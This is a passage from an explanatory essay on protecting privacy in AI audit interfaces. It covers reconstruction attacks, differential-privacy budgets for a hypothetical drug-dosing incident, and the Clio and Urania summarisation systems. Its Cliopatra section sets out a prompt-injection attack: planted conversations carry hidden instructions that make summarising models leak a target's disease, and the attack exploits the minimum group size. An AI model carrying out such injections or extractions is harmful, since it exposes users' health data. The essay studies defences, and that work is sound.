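Abowd and colleagues answered by looking at the people for whom this guess fails. In the fully reconstructed blocks, they counted 3.4 million people who differed from their neighbours in race or ethnicity and were the only person of their sex and age group in the block. Guessing the majority is always wrong for these people, but the reconstruction was right 95% of the time. An attacker could not have learned a person's race or ethnicity this way if that person's own answers had been missing from the tables.

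This seems the better way to measure a privacy loss. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. They do not count it as an attack on the participants, because it tells readers something about every smoker, including those who took no part. By the same reasoning, a finding that the faulty update mostly misled parents does not breach any particular parent's privacy, although it may affect what others suspect.

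Researchers have also argued about a method that ranks reconstructed records by how likely they are to be real. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022) reports that the method recovered more records exactly than all but the most detailed baseline guesses. But according to *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023), the rare records it produced almost never existed in the original data. This is a serious weakness because rare records most need protection. The criticism does not affect the blocks where Abowd and colleagues showed that only one reconstruction is possible.

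So the tables did expose many records, and the dispute is now mainly about how much harm this could do. An attacker had to know a person's name, address, sex and age, and commercial databases were a poor source of these details in 2010. Only 37% of the commercial records the team tested matched the census on a person's address, sex and age group. The attack revealed only race and ethnicity, although Abowd and colleagues point out that the same approach could reveal more sensitive answers, such as whether a child was adopted.

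In the dosing example, only 200 of the 10 million users received the dangerous advice, so someone who guesses that nobody did is right about 99.998% of them. Against that baseline, an attack with 99% accuracy could be worthless. A provider that tests its own interface should measure how many of the 200 an attacker can find, and how many other users the attacker wrongly identifies as having received the advice.

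### Questions in ordinary English

Many audit queries depend on what people said, so a provider might let investigators write query conditions in ordinary English and have a language model judge which users meet them. That would make the log much more useful, but it would also restore the power that Diffix's designers removed.

Suppose, in the dosing example, that an employee of the regulator wants to know which of 100 colleagues have ever asked about overdosing. The interface returns only counts, with noise of standard deviation 4. This noise would barely affect question A, where an error of 4 in 200 is 2%. The employee limits every question to the workplace and adds an arbitrary condition that splits the colleagues, such as a surname with an even number of letters or a birthday in the first half of the month. If the answers behaved like those in Cohen and Nissim's simulation, about 2,050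 questions would correctly show whether each of 99 of the 100 colleagues had asked about overdosing. At one question every ten seconds, that would take less than six hours.

A minimum group size would hide many of these counts, since few of the colleagues are likely to have asked about overdosing. But if the interface supports "or", the employee can get around the minimum, as with a tracker, by adding the same large, unrelated group to every question and treating its size as one more unknown in the calculation.

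The attack requires the employee to know which colleagues meet each condition, and the model must be able to work this out from the log. Names and birthdays work well if the model can see account details. If it sees only conversations, the employee has to rely on facts that colleagues have probably mentioned, such as their town, job or children. Some colleagues will never have mentioned them, which would make the attack less accurate. Cohen and Nissim had a tidy table with one row per loan, so their figures probably overstate how well the attack would work on a log.

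However, the model's mistakes do not reliably protect against the attack. If the model misclassifies a novelist's research as a personal question about overdosing, it may repeat the mistake in every count. The attack would then recover the model's label for each person, and the employee might believe a false accusation.

The provider could also watch for suspicious questions. Francis and colleagues observe that a reconstruction attack on their system leaves a distinctive pattern, because no honest analyst has a reason to cut up random identifiers. Questions about people whose surnames have an even number of letters would also stand out, but a long series of questions about towns, jobs and hobbies could look like ordinary research.

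A short, fixed menu of statistics avoids most of this. Suppose the regulator can see only national totals for each week and each version of the model. Someone who opens the page repeatedly gets the same few dozen numbers about 10 million users and can't single out a workplace. The menu becomes riskier as the provider adds smaller areas and more characteristics, and once it offers several figures per user, it resembles the census tables.

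### What an audit interface has to limit

*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) concludes that data that accurately supports arbitrarily many analyses is mathematically equivalent to the confidential records. Better software can't remove this conflict between accuracy and confidentiality, so a provider that wants to protect its users has to limit how many questions people ask, how accurate the answers are, or which groups the questions can cover.

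Noise alone would be a poor choice for the dosing example. To protect the records against tens of millions of random questions about all 10 million users, the errors would have to be at least comparable to √10,000,000, or about 3,200, and far larger if there were no limit on questions. The regulator could not tell 200 affected users from none. Limiting the number of questions allows much smaller errors. Dwork and Nissim noted in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that such limits become realistic as databases grow, because people may need far fewer answers than there are records. A regulator investigating one faulty update might need a few dozen counts. However, a single limit has to cover everyone who queries the interface, because they could compare answers.

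Despite these results, some counts can be released without allowing reconstruction. The answer to question A and half a year of weekly totals for question B come to 27 numbers, too few for anyone to reconstruct 10 million records. A well-informed outsider might still learn something about one person from a small total, but through side information and differencing rather than reconstruction.

An interface can also be unsafe even when reconstruction fails. Dwork and colleagues give the example of publishing a random sample of complete records. If the provider published every conversation of 100 users chosen at random from 10 million, an attacker could not use them to reconstruct the other users' conversations, but everything those 100 people had said would be public.

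## Differential privacy and the cost of each answer

A provider can protect its log by adding noise and limiting questions. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith defined in 2006, gives a way to calculate how much noise to add and how many questions to allow. It limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of any answer. This limit holds regardless of the questioner's side information or computing power, as Vadhan explains in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017).

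### The definition

Imagine two logs, *x* and *x*′, that are identical except that one of them lacks everything a particular person said. An interface *M* that adds some randomness to its answers is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of logs and every set of possible answers *T*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) is in *T*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) is in *T*] + δ.

Here e is about 2.718. If δ is zero, ε = 0.1 means that one person's data can make an answer at most 1.11 times as likely, and ε = 1 means at most 2.72 times. The rule also applies with the two logs swapped, so the data can't make an answer less likely by more than the same factor. At ε = 0, the answers would not depend on the log and would be useless.

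The same factor limits how far an answer can change someone's beliefs. Suppose, in the dosing example, that an outsider knows everything about the other users and thinks there is a 1 in 50,000 chance that a colleague received the dangerous advice. After one answer with ε = 1, the outsider could raise that estimate to at most about 1 in 18,400. An outsider who started at 50% could reach at most 73%.

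The δ allows for a small probability that the limit fails. Vadhan describes it as an upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe, such as publishing the whole log, and says it must be much smaller than one divided by the number of people. A common choice is one in a million (10⁻⁶), which is too large for the provider in the dosing example. An interface that gave each user's full history a one-in-a-million chance of being published would satisfy the definition, but with 10 million users it would expose ten people on average. Ordinary noise does not fail in this way, but a provider that relies on the definition alone should choose a smaller δ, such as 10⁻⁹.

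### Adding noise to one count

The standard way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism:

1. The provider works out how much one person could change the true answer. This is the query's sensitivity. For a count of users it is 1, because each user counts once or not at all.
2. The interface draws a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The probability of a value *z* is proportional to e^(−|*z*|/*b*), where *b* is the sensitivity divided by ε.
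3. The interface adds this number to the true count and returns the result.

Suppose a regulator asks question A with ε = 1 and gets 203. If the colleague is among the 200 affected users, the noise was +3. If not, the true count is 199 and the noise was +4, which is less likely than +3 by a factor of e. An answer of 197 would instead be e times as likely if the colleague is not among the affected users. No answer can be more than e times as likely in one case as in the other.

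The noise exceeds 3*b* in either direction only about 5% of the time. At ε = 1, the answer to question A is therefore within about 3 of the truth in 95% of cases, and the regulator will almost certainly see a number close to 200. The margin would be the same with 10,000 users or 10 billion.

### What a hundred questions cost

If an interface answers several questions, their ε values add up. Steinke (2022) proves this in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*. Each answer can shift the odds by a factor of e^ε, and the factors for independent answers multiply. The provider can therefore set a total ε, called the privacy budget, and subtract each answer's ε from it.

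Suppose the budget is ε = 1 and the regulator wants 100 counts of equal accuracy. Each count gets ε = 0.01, so the noise is 100 times as large as it would be if one count used the whole budget, and each count is accurate only to within about ±300. The answer to question A might be −50 or 450, and the regulator could not tell whether anyone had received the advice.

Steinke shows that nobody can improve on this addition if δ is zero, because one person might be included in all 100 counts and every answer might happen to point towards that person. But this requires all 100 random numbers to be positive, which has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Usually some answers point one way and some the other, and they partly cancel. If the provider accepts a small δ, it can use a better rule called advanced composition. For *k* questions that each cost ε₀, the total is

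ε = ½*k*ε₀² + ε₀√(2*k* ln(1/δ)).

With 100 questions, a total of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, each question can have ε₀ = 0.0187 instead of 0.01, which reduces the margin from ±300 to about ±160. The noise now grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions need about twice as much noise.

Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, reduces the margin further, to about ±83 for the same 100 questions under Steinke's exact formula. With the stricter δ of 10⁻⁹, the margins become about ±195 for Laplace noise and ±108 for Gaussian noise.

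The reconstruction attack on 100 colleagues would fail by the same arithmetic. It needed about 2,050 counts, each with noise of standard deviation 4. Keeping all of them within ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ would raise that standard deviation to about 190, so the interface would not have to recognise the attack or ban strange conditions. It could even accept conditions in ordinary English, as long as the language model judged each user using only that user's data.

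A provider could divide the budget unequally, for example by giving question A a tenth of it and accepting a margin of ±30. Steinke points out that dividing the budget requires a value judgement, because more accuracy for one question means less for the others.

### Protecting a conversation or a person

The definition compares two logs that differ by one person's data, but some systems use logs that differ by only one conversation. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private system, built at Google, that summarises chatbot conversations. The system protects only single conversations, and the paper leaves protection for all of a user's conversations as an open problem.

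The difference between protecting each conversation and protecting each user is large for frequent users. Mathematically, someone with 300 conversations is like a group of 300 people, so a guarantee of ε = 1 per conversation allows up to ε = 300 for that user. The odds could then change by a factor with 131 digits, which is effectively no protection. This is the worst case, and many statistics would reveal far less. But someone who asked about overdosing every night for most of a year would benefit little from having each night protected separately.

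*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, says that user-level protection often gives the clearest and most meaningful guarantee. A compromise is to choose a conversation-level ε that gives most users adequate protection. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a data release that guaranteed a user-level ε to 99% of people but gave the most active 1% weaker protection. It also notes that adding inactive users weakens the guarantee for others, because the most active 1% then includes more people. In a chatbot log, that 1% might well include people who discuss their health with the model every day.

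To protect whole users, the provider has to limit how much each one can contribute to a count. This happens automatically when it counts users, but not when it counts conversations. If one user could have received the dangerous advice any number of times, no finite amount of noise would hide them. With a limit of five conversations per user, a count at ε = 1 would be within about 15 of the true number for those conversations, but it would omit any beyond a user's fifth.

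*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), which describes a Google system, explains this trade-off. A low limit makes totals too small, while a high one adds unnecessary noise. The best limit depends on the data, so the system uses part of its privacy budget to estimate one, such as a value that covers 83% of users. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) addresses the same trade-off with Yelp reviews, mainly testing limits of one and two per reviewer.

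For question A, the provider should search every conversation for dangerous advice before applying the limit, and then count each affected user once. If it instead kept five random conversations from each user and searched only those, it would have less than a 2% chance of finding the single bad reply received by someone with 300 conversations.

### Why weekly figures are expensive

Steinke warns that a regularly updated total can expose one person, for example if it rises on the day an employee is out for a medical appointment. Question B has this weakness because it asks for a series of totals about many of the same people.

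Suppose the regulator wants 26 weekly counts and the 200 affected users received the advice over four weeks, about 50 in each (the timing is invented, like the rest of the case). A user could receive bad advice every week, so removing that person could change all 26 counts. With a total budget of ε = 1, each count gets 1/26 of the budget and is accurate to within about ±78, so an increase of 50 is too small to distinguish reliably from the noise.

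The provider can avoid this by counting each user only in the first week they received the advice. Each person then affects at most one weekly total, so every week can use the full ε = 1, with a margin of ±3. The regulator would clearly see the increase, but could not tell whether the same people kept getting bad advice.

This method requires the provider to remember whom it has already counted. *Keeping a Secret Requires a Good Memory* (2026) proves that, for some problems, a private algorithm needs memory that grows with the number of users who have reached their limit. A large provider is unlikely to run short of memory, but if it deletes old conversations, it would have to keep a separate list of people who had received dangerous drug advice, and that list would need as much protection as the log.

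Another option is to renew the budget every week. Apple has done something similar with statistics from its devices. Its documented guarantees range from ε = 2 to ε = 16 per user per day, depending on the feature, according to Damien Desfontaines's blog *Ted is writing things*. Weekly renewal at ε = 1 would give the regulator accurate figures, but someone who appeared in all 26 weeks would have a weaker total guarantee of ε = 26. A provider that does this should say that the ε = 1 guarantee covers each week of a person's activity separately, not all 26 weeks together.

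### Getting more from the same budget

The benefit of counting each user in only one week extends to any question that divides people into groups that don't overlap. Removing one person changes only one group, so the whole table uses no more of the privacy budget than a single count. Liu and colleagues call this parallel composition. The regulator could get the number of affected users in every country at ε = 1, with each figure within about ±3, as long as the provider assigned each account to one country. Errors build up when the figures are added, so a total over 50 countries would be within about ±20.

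The names of the groups can also reveal information. A table of affected users by drug might have a row for a very rare medicine, and the row's presence alone would show that somebody had asked about it. Vadhan describes a method that adds noise to every count above zero and then drops any row whose noisy count is too low. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, his formula gives a cutoff of about 30. This resembles a minimum group size, but because the method adds noise first, a row's appearance or disappearance reveals very little about any one person. With this cutoff, the method would usually hide a drug that affected only ten users.

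The *sparse vector technique* makes frequent checks cheap when most of them find nothing. It can work as an alarm in the dosing example:

1. The provider chooses a threshold, such as 100 users, and adds noise to it once.
2. Each day the interface counts the users who have received dangerous drug advice so far, adds fresh noise and compares the result with the noisy threshold.
3. If the count is lower, the interface reports only that there is no alarm.
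4. If the count is higher, it raises the alarm, gives a noisy count and stops.

Vadhan's proof shows that the daily reports of "no alarm" together use the same amount of privacy budget however many there are, because one random change to the threshold protects the whole series. With a total of ε = 1, the provider could check every day for a year. In at least 95% of cases, the alarm would stay silent while the count was below about 29 and would go off by the time it reached about 172. It would therefore detect the 200 affected users, and the count it gave would be accurate to within about ±12. Publishing a noisy count every day on the same budget would make each count accurate only to within about ±1,100. However, someone has to think of the category "dangerous drug advice" before the alarm can count it, and a second alarm needs new budget.

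*Private multiplicative weights* extends this idea to very large numbers of questions. The interface builds a rough statistical model of the users, starting with every combination of characteristics equally common. For each new question, it compares the model's answer with the true answer, adding noise to the comparison. If the two are close, it returns the model's answer. If not, it uses some of the privacy budget to make a noisy count and corrects the model with the result. Vadhan shows that only a limited number of corrections are necessary, so most answers use almost none of the budget. An older method, SmallDB, produces a small artificial dataset that gives approximately correct answers to a list of questions chosen in advance.

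These methods can answer more questions than there are people, but they are too inaccurate for rare incidents. Suppose the provider records 20 yes-or-no characteristics for each of its 10 million users and wants to answer questions about every combination of them, roughly 3.5 billion questions. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Vadhan's formula for private multiplicative weights gives an error of about 55,000 users, ignoring unknown constant factors. That is only 0.6% of all users, which may be acceptable for studying common uses of an AI model. But the method could estimate that nobody had received the dangerous advice, and the error would be too small to trigger a correction.

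### Why separate budgets add up

Suppose two agencies each have a privacy budget of ε = 1, and an employee at each one asks how many affected users fit the description of the same colleague. The true answer is 0 or 1, and each agency receives it with its own random noise added. If both employees were 50% sure beforehand that the colleague was affected, a single answer could raise that to at most 73%, but by comparing answers they could reach 88%. Employees at ten agencies who compared answers could exceed 99.99%.

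Ten answers at ε = 1 each give the people in the log a total guarantee of ε = 10, whether one agency asks all ten questions or ten agencies ask one each, and whatever each agency's contract says. The provider could set one privacy budget for all agencies, or it could give every agency the same noisy answer to the same question. Repeating an answer uses no more of the budget, because averaging identical answers doesn't remove any noise.

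Separate budgets are still much better than separate minimum group sizes, which may offer no protection once people combine answers. According to Steinke, one advantage of differential privacy is that organisations holding data on the same people can keep some protection without coordinating. But the protection weakens with each additional organisation, and somebody has to decide how many can have access.

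### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy allows people to draw conclusions about a population, such as that smoking causes cancer or that the faulty update mostly misled parents. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) notes that such conclusions can affect people, for example if an insurer raises a smoker's premiums.

The guarantee also weakens for larger groups. At ε = 1 per person, the guarantee is ε = 4 for a family of four and ε = 100 for a workplace of 100. An interface could therefore reveal that many people at a particular clinic had asked about overdosing, without revealing which ones. The clinic's staff might reasonably feel that this had harmed them all.

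Noise can harm small groups in another way. It affects their figures most and can create or worsen systematic bias, according to slides about NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. In a hypothetical case with a margin of ±30, a regulator would notice 150 affected users who wrote in English but could miss 20 who wrote in Welsh. The provider might then fix the problem only in English.

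According to the slides, differential privacy also does not necessarily protect the stored data, which a hacker could still steal. In an older method called randomised response, each person randomly changes some of their answers before handing them over, so there is no accurate central record to steal. But the noise from 10 million people adds up. At ε = 1, a count would be accurate only to within about ±6,000, which is too imprecise to detect the 200 affected users. The provider can get a margin of ±3 only if it keeps accurate records and people trust it with them.

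The mathematics does not determine what ε should be. Vadhan suggests a small constant such as 0.1, and Steinke gives about 1 as an example. Liu and colleagues describe one of their settings as "high privacy" although its parts add up to at least ε = 4, which allows the odds to change by a factor of 55. These figures are not directly comparable, because a guarantee may cover one day, one conversation or everything a person ever said. NIST, the US standards agency, published its final guidelines in 2025 partly because such claims were hard to judge without standards. A provider that advertises differential privacy should at least publish its total ε and δ, whom or what they protect, and for how long.

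### When the budget runs out

A serious practical objection is that each answer in an investigation can raise new questions. The regulator might find that most of the affected users were parents, then want to know which drugs they asked about, and then whether an earlier version of the model had made the same mistake. By the time the investigators understood what to ask, they might have no budget left. The provider would then have to refuse a useful question or exceed its limit. Dwork and Roth accept that the budget eventually runs out, and say the aim of research is to postpone this as long as possible.

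Investigators can make the privacy budget last longer by reusing answers. Once a noisy count is published, any number of agencies can read it and do any calculation on it without using more of the budget. Investigators also don't have to plan every question in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced ways to track the budget when investigators decide how much to use on each question after seeing the earlier answers. A filter stops them before they exceed a fixed total, while an odometer keeps a running estimate of how much they have used. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) shows that, if the total is fixed beforehand, this flexibility need not use any more of the budget than advanced composition does. An investigator could begin with rough counts that use little of the budget and save most of it for whatever looked suspicious.

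Better accounting of privacy loss can also allow more questions, though not unlimited ones. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013), worked out exactly how much privacy a series of answers can lose when only their ε and δ are known. Later researchers have obtained tighter limits by using more information about the noise, as *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes.

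New users add to the privacy budget because no query has yet used their data. New conversations with existing users do not add to it unless the provider guarantees privacy only for each user's activity within a set period.

The strongest reply is that without a privacy budget, every answer would still reduce privacy, but the provider would no longer measure by how much. Dwork and Roth stress that too many overly accurate answers destroy privacy under any method, as the reconstruction attacks showed.

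These replies work well for an investigation that needs a few dozen statistics. They are less convincing when nobody yet knows what went wrong, since investigators may need to ask hundreds of questions to find the right one. Those investigators would probably do better to read a limited number of conversations under separate controls and save the privacy budget for checking how common a problem is. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover reading conversations or identifying the people who need a warning, because differential privacy is designed to hide that information.

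### Which counts are safe and what they can detect

Within a fixed user-level budget, the wording of a count query matters much less than it did for the simpler rules. A count aimed at one colleague is as safe as question A, because the noise hides the difference between 0 and 1. The provider mainly has to decide which counts are worth the cost. One possible plan for the dosing example, with a total budget of ε = 1 and Laplace noise, is:

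| Count | Share of ε | Margin in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| A: all affected users | 0.1 | ±30 |
| B: newly affected users in each of 26 weeks | 0.5 | ±6 |
| Affected users in each country | 0.2 | ±15 |
| Two follow-up counts | 0.1 each | ±30 |

The regulator would see about 200 affected users, a clear rise after the update, and any country with a large share of the cases. It could use the two follow-up counts to test possible explanations, such as whether most of the affected users had asked about a child's dose. Counts of conversations, overlapping weekly totals and detailed figures for small towns would need more privacy budget or give less useful answers.

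As a rough rule, the smallest incident that a count can reliably detect is twice its margin. If the regulator treats any result above the margin as a possible incident, a count with a true value of zero will cause a false alarm about 2.5% of the time, and an incident of twice the margin will be missed about as often. With a single question at ε = 1, the regulator can therefore detect an incident that affected six of the 10 million users. With 100 equal questions, the smallest detectable incident affects about 600 users under simple addition, 320 with advanced composition and 170 with Gaussian noise, the last two at δ = 10⁻⁶. The regulator should also expect two or three false alarms from 100 questions.

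To detect 200 affected users reliably, each count needs a margin of error of at most ±100. A privacy budget of ε = 1 would allow about 33 such counts with Laplace noise, or about 85 with Gaussian noise and δ = 10⁻⁹.

These figures include only the noise added for privacy. The program that reads the conversations will also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the 10 million users, it would add 1,000 false cases to the 200 real ones. The answer to question A would then be about 1,200, with a small margin of error that didn't account for the false cases. The weekly figures would be more useful because the false cases would appear both before and after the update. If they were evenly spread, at about 40 a week, the regulator could still see the weekly count rise to about 90 when the faulty version came out.

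## Summaries of conversations written by language models

Question C is about which kinds of request led to the dangerous advice. Counting the requests of each kind requires first identifying the kinds, which means reading the conversations. A provider can have a language model read them and write short descriptions, such as "parents asked how to scale down an adult dose", so that the regulator never sees a transcript. But the provider can't add a little noise to a sentence as it can to a number, so it needs other ways to keep one person's details out of the descriptions.

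### How Clio works

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude, and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

1. Staff choose a set of conversations, usually a random sample. They can first have a model keep only those that fit a description, such as conversations about an election.
2. A small model reads each conversation separately and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, in one or two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
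3. A program turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the answers into groups.
4. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A larger model reads 50 answers from each remaining group, and 50 similar answers from outside it, and writes a short name and a two-sentence description. Its instructions also tell it to omit private information.
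6. Another model checks each description, and the system removes any group whose description contains private information.

Researchers see only the groups that remain. Tamkin and colleagues thought differential privacy would be difficult to apply to such detailed text, so they relied on several imperfect safeguards applied one after another. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

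Clio works best for studying common behaviour. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding rare behaviour and can't prove that something did not happen. In the dosing example, the provider would have to screen all its conversations for dangerous advice and then group only the matches. If each of the 10 million users had one conversation, screening them all with a small model would cost about $4,500 at the paper's prices.

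But false alarms could easily outnumber the 200 real cases, as with the counts, and most of the groups would then describe harmless conversations. Anthropic's safety filters wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players who discussed monsters' combat statistics. The provider would need a more careful model, or a pharmacist, to check the matches before anyone grouped them.

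Screening also makes each group reveal more about the people in it. Everyone in a correctly screened group has received dangerous advice, whereas people in an ordinary group about medicines have only asked about medicines.

Anthropic also uses Clio to find people who break its rules. For this, it turns off the minimum group size and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts. In one case, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request looked harmless, but Anthropic used the group to find a coordinated operation and removed the accounts. With these settings, Clio can search for people, as questions E and F require. A regulator should therefore ask any provider that uses such a system which safeguards are on.

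### Anthropic's own privacy tests

Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a person, a small organisation or a small community, such as a village of 100 people. They had a model score text from a run on 5,000 conversations, on a scale from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and counted scores of 1 and 2 as failures. About 10% of the original conversations failed, and so did about 1.5% of the short answers from step 2. None of the group descriptions scored below 4.

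They also tested the scoring model on 1,237 descriptions. The team had added invented private details, such as names and addresses, to about half of them. The model classified 98% of the descriptions correctly.

The results on accidental leaks are encouraging, but the test was small. If the groups averaged 100 conversations, as in the paper's cost estimate, there were about 50 descriptions to check. A system that leaked in 3% of its descriptions would pass a test of that size about one time in five. The test also used ordinary conversations, and nobody was trying to make Clio leak.

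### The Cliopatra attack

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) studies an attacker who tries to find out which disease a particular person discussed with a model. The attacker already knows the person's age, gender and at least one symptom, perhaps from a friend or a public post, and has a list of possible diseases. The attacker also knows how the system works, can read the published descriptions, and can open accounts and hold conversations with the model.

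The attack uses prompt injection, which means giving a model text that it mistakes for instructions. In outline:

1. The attacker plants conversations that resemble what the target probably said, so that the system puts them in the target's group.
2. Instructions hidden in the planted conversations lead the models to keep personal details and include them in the group's description.
3. The attacker plants one conversation fewer than the minimum group size. The group can then appear only if another conversation joins it, and that conversation is probably the target's.
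4. The attacker looks for a description that matches the target and reads the disease from it.

The minimum group size, which should hide the target, thus helps to confirm that the target is there.

Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Anthropic's system, which they built from the published instructions, rather than the live system. They ran the copy on 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. To avoid exposing real patients, they generated 100 artificial target conversations from artificial medical records covering 47 diseases, and attacked them one at a time. They repeated the test with four families of models.

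With Claude models and one known symptom, an attacker who always gave an answer was right about 34% of the targets. Guessing from the person's age, gender and symptom would have been right about 22%. But the attacker can also stay silent unless a description matches the target and names a disease. The results were then very different:

| Models in the copy | Targets for which the attacker gave an answer | Answers that were right | Guesses that would have been right for the same targets |
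|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% | 20% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% | 24% |

The figure for Qwen may be high partly because Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. Claude models protected more people, but the attacker still learned the diseases of 17 of the 100 targets and had good reason to trust the answers. An attacker who could only guess would be wrong too often to use the answers against a colleague.

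The attack became much weaker in larger datasets, because the planted conversations ended up in the target's group less often. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker could name a disease for 26% of the targets in a dataset of 1,000 conversations, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000. The answers were still all correct, although 2% of 100 targets is two people. Guesses based on the symptoms would have been right about half the time.

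Clio's final check did not catch these leaks. Annamalai and colleagues ran it on 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and all of them passed, more than half with the best possible score. The checking model's explanations cited the absence of names and the fact that many people share an age and a gender. But the attacker was looking for one person whose age, gender and symptoms they already knew, and a model that sees only the description can't take that knowledge into account.

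In another version, the attacker disguised the result as a question about an unrelated subject. With Claude models, the attacker could name a disease for 25% of the targets, even though only about 15% of the descriptions for correctly grouped targets still mentioned the person's age, gender or symptoms. A human reviewer could easily miss a description disguised this way.

Some test conditions favoured the attacker. The artificial patients stated their age, gender, symptoms and disease in a single conversation, which many real users would not do. In another test, the attacker extracted secret software keys from 56 of 100 conversations, but the targets had asked the model to reproduce the key exactly. That request probably helped keep the key in the first summary.

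### Whether the attack would work on the real system

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when Annamalai and colleagues reported it, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it published the results of its pilot with outside researchers, along with the audit in which specialists at Imperial College London identified nobody in two weeks. The specialists had the published descriptions, a document setting out the risks the system should guard against, and $1,000 in Claude credits. Anthropic had already collected the conversations, so the specialists could not plant any.

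Anthropic discusses planted conversations in the current version of that document but judges them impractical. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough group, and get past automated and human reviewers. Anthropic separately concludes that dishonest researchers could do little, because they don't run the queries themselves and Anthropic reviews their study designs.

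Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher, or someone a researcher knows, could also plant conversations. This attacker would know the question in advance and might know the dates. An attack might require millions of planted conversations, but they cite Anthropic's reporting on misuse as evidence that malicious users already operate on that scale.

Annamalai and colleagues are right that the audit did not test this attacker, and Anthropic's published reasoning does not cover a researcher who plants conversations. But random sampling protects users more than their reply suggests. Suppose a study samples one conversation in 1,000 (an invented rate). To get 49 planted conversations into the sample, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000, which may be affordable. However many they plant, the target's conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. The 2% success rate that Annamalai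 and colleagues report assumes it has been selected, so the overall chance would be about 1 in 50,000. Someone who discussed their illness with the model every day would face a higher risk.

The audit is therefore good evidence that an outsider who only reads the results would struggle to identify anyone. Cliopatra is good evidence that all of Clio's safeguards can fail together, which matters because Anthropic's case for Clio relied on having several. Neither shows how often the attack would succeed against the live system. Anthropic could find out by planting artificial conversations, including an artificial target, before a real study. An independent test would be especially useful because Anthropic and Kairouz both have an interest in the result. Kairouz works at Google and helped design Urania, Google's alternative to Clio.

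A summary of the dosing incident would lack much of Clio's protection. The provider would search every conversation instead of a sample, the subject would be public, and the models would group only a few hundred conversations. The attack worked best on small datasets. However, the attacker would have to get the faulty model to give dangerous advice in the planted conversations before the provider collected them. The provider could block most such attacks by using only conversations from before the incident became public.

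Annamalai and colleagues argue that similar systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have the same weakness, but they didn't test any of them. OpenAI's system seems less exposed because its models choose from fixed lists of labels. Planted instructions might make one of these models choose the wrong label, but they can't make it output a sentence about someone's illness.

### How Urania limits what a model can reveal

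The Urania system from Liu and colleagues also uses a fixed list, and adds noise at each point where private information could reach the final description:

1. A model summarises each conversation separately, and a program turns the summary into an embedding.
2. A differentially private version of k-means chooses a central point for each group, with enough noise to limit the effect of any one conversation. Each conversation joins the group with the nearest central point.
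3. The system adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group that then seems too small.
4. A model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining group, one at a time, and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200.
5. The system counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones.
6. A model writes the group's description from these keywords alone.

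The keyword list could itself reveal a rare disease or a name, so Liu and colleagues built one version of the list from public conversations and others with a differentially private method that keeps only words found in many conversations.

The overall privacy guarantee is the sum of the ε values for the central points, the group sizes and the keyword counts. Writing the description uses no more of the privacy budget, because the model sees only results that are already differentially private. The model may write a poor description, but it can't repeat details from the conversations that are missing from those results.

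The models in the earlier steps do read private conversations, and hidden instructions could make them produce the wrong output. If an attacker plants a conversation that tells the model to choose the wrong keywords, that conversation can still add at most five words from the list to the counts, and the noise is large enough to hide any five. The model reads each conversation separately, so the planted instructions can't change which keywords it chooses for the target's conversation. Even if the attacker fills the rest of the target's group with planted conversations and knows exactly what they contributed, the noise limits what the remaining counts reveal about the target.

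Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, say that this design makes it impossible for the model to reveal sensitive data, even through prompt injection. This claim is too strong, because the protection depends on ε. Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a worst-case version of Urania, in which the list of keywords was the list of possible diseases. Depending on the models, 15% to 51% of the attacker's answers were right at ε = 25, and 58% to 100% were right at ε = 50. Annamalai and colleagues chose these very weak privacy settings to compare Urania with Clio's final check, and did not test the much smaller values that would give useful protection.

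Liu and colleagues' own attack is weaker evidence about Urania's protection because it barely worked even on the unprotected system, a simplified copy of Clio. They tried to detect whether a sensitive conversation was among 100 artificial ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.58 against the Clio copy and 0.53 against Urania.

### What the protection costs

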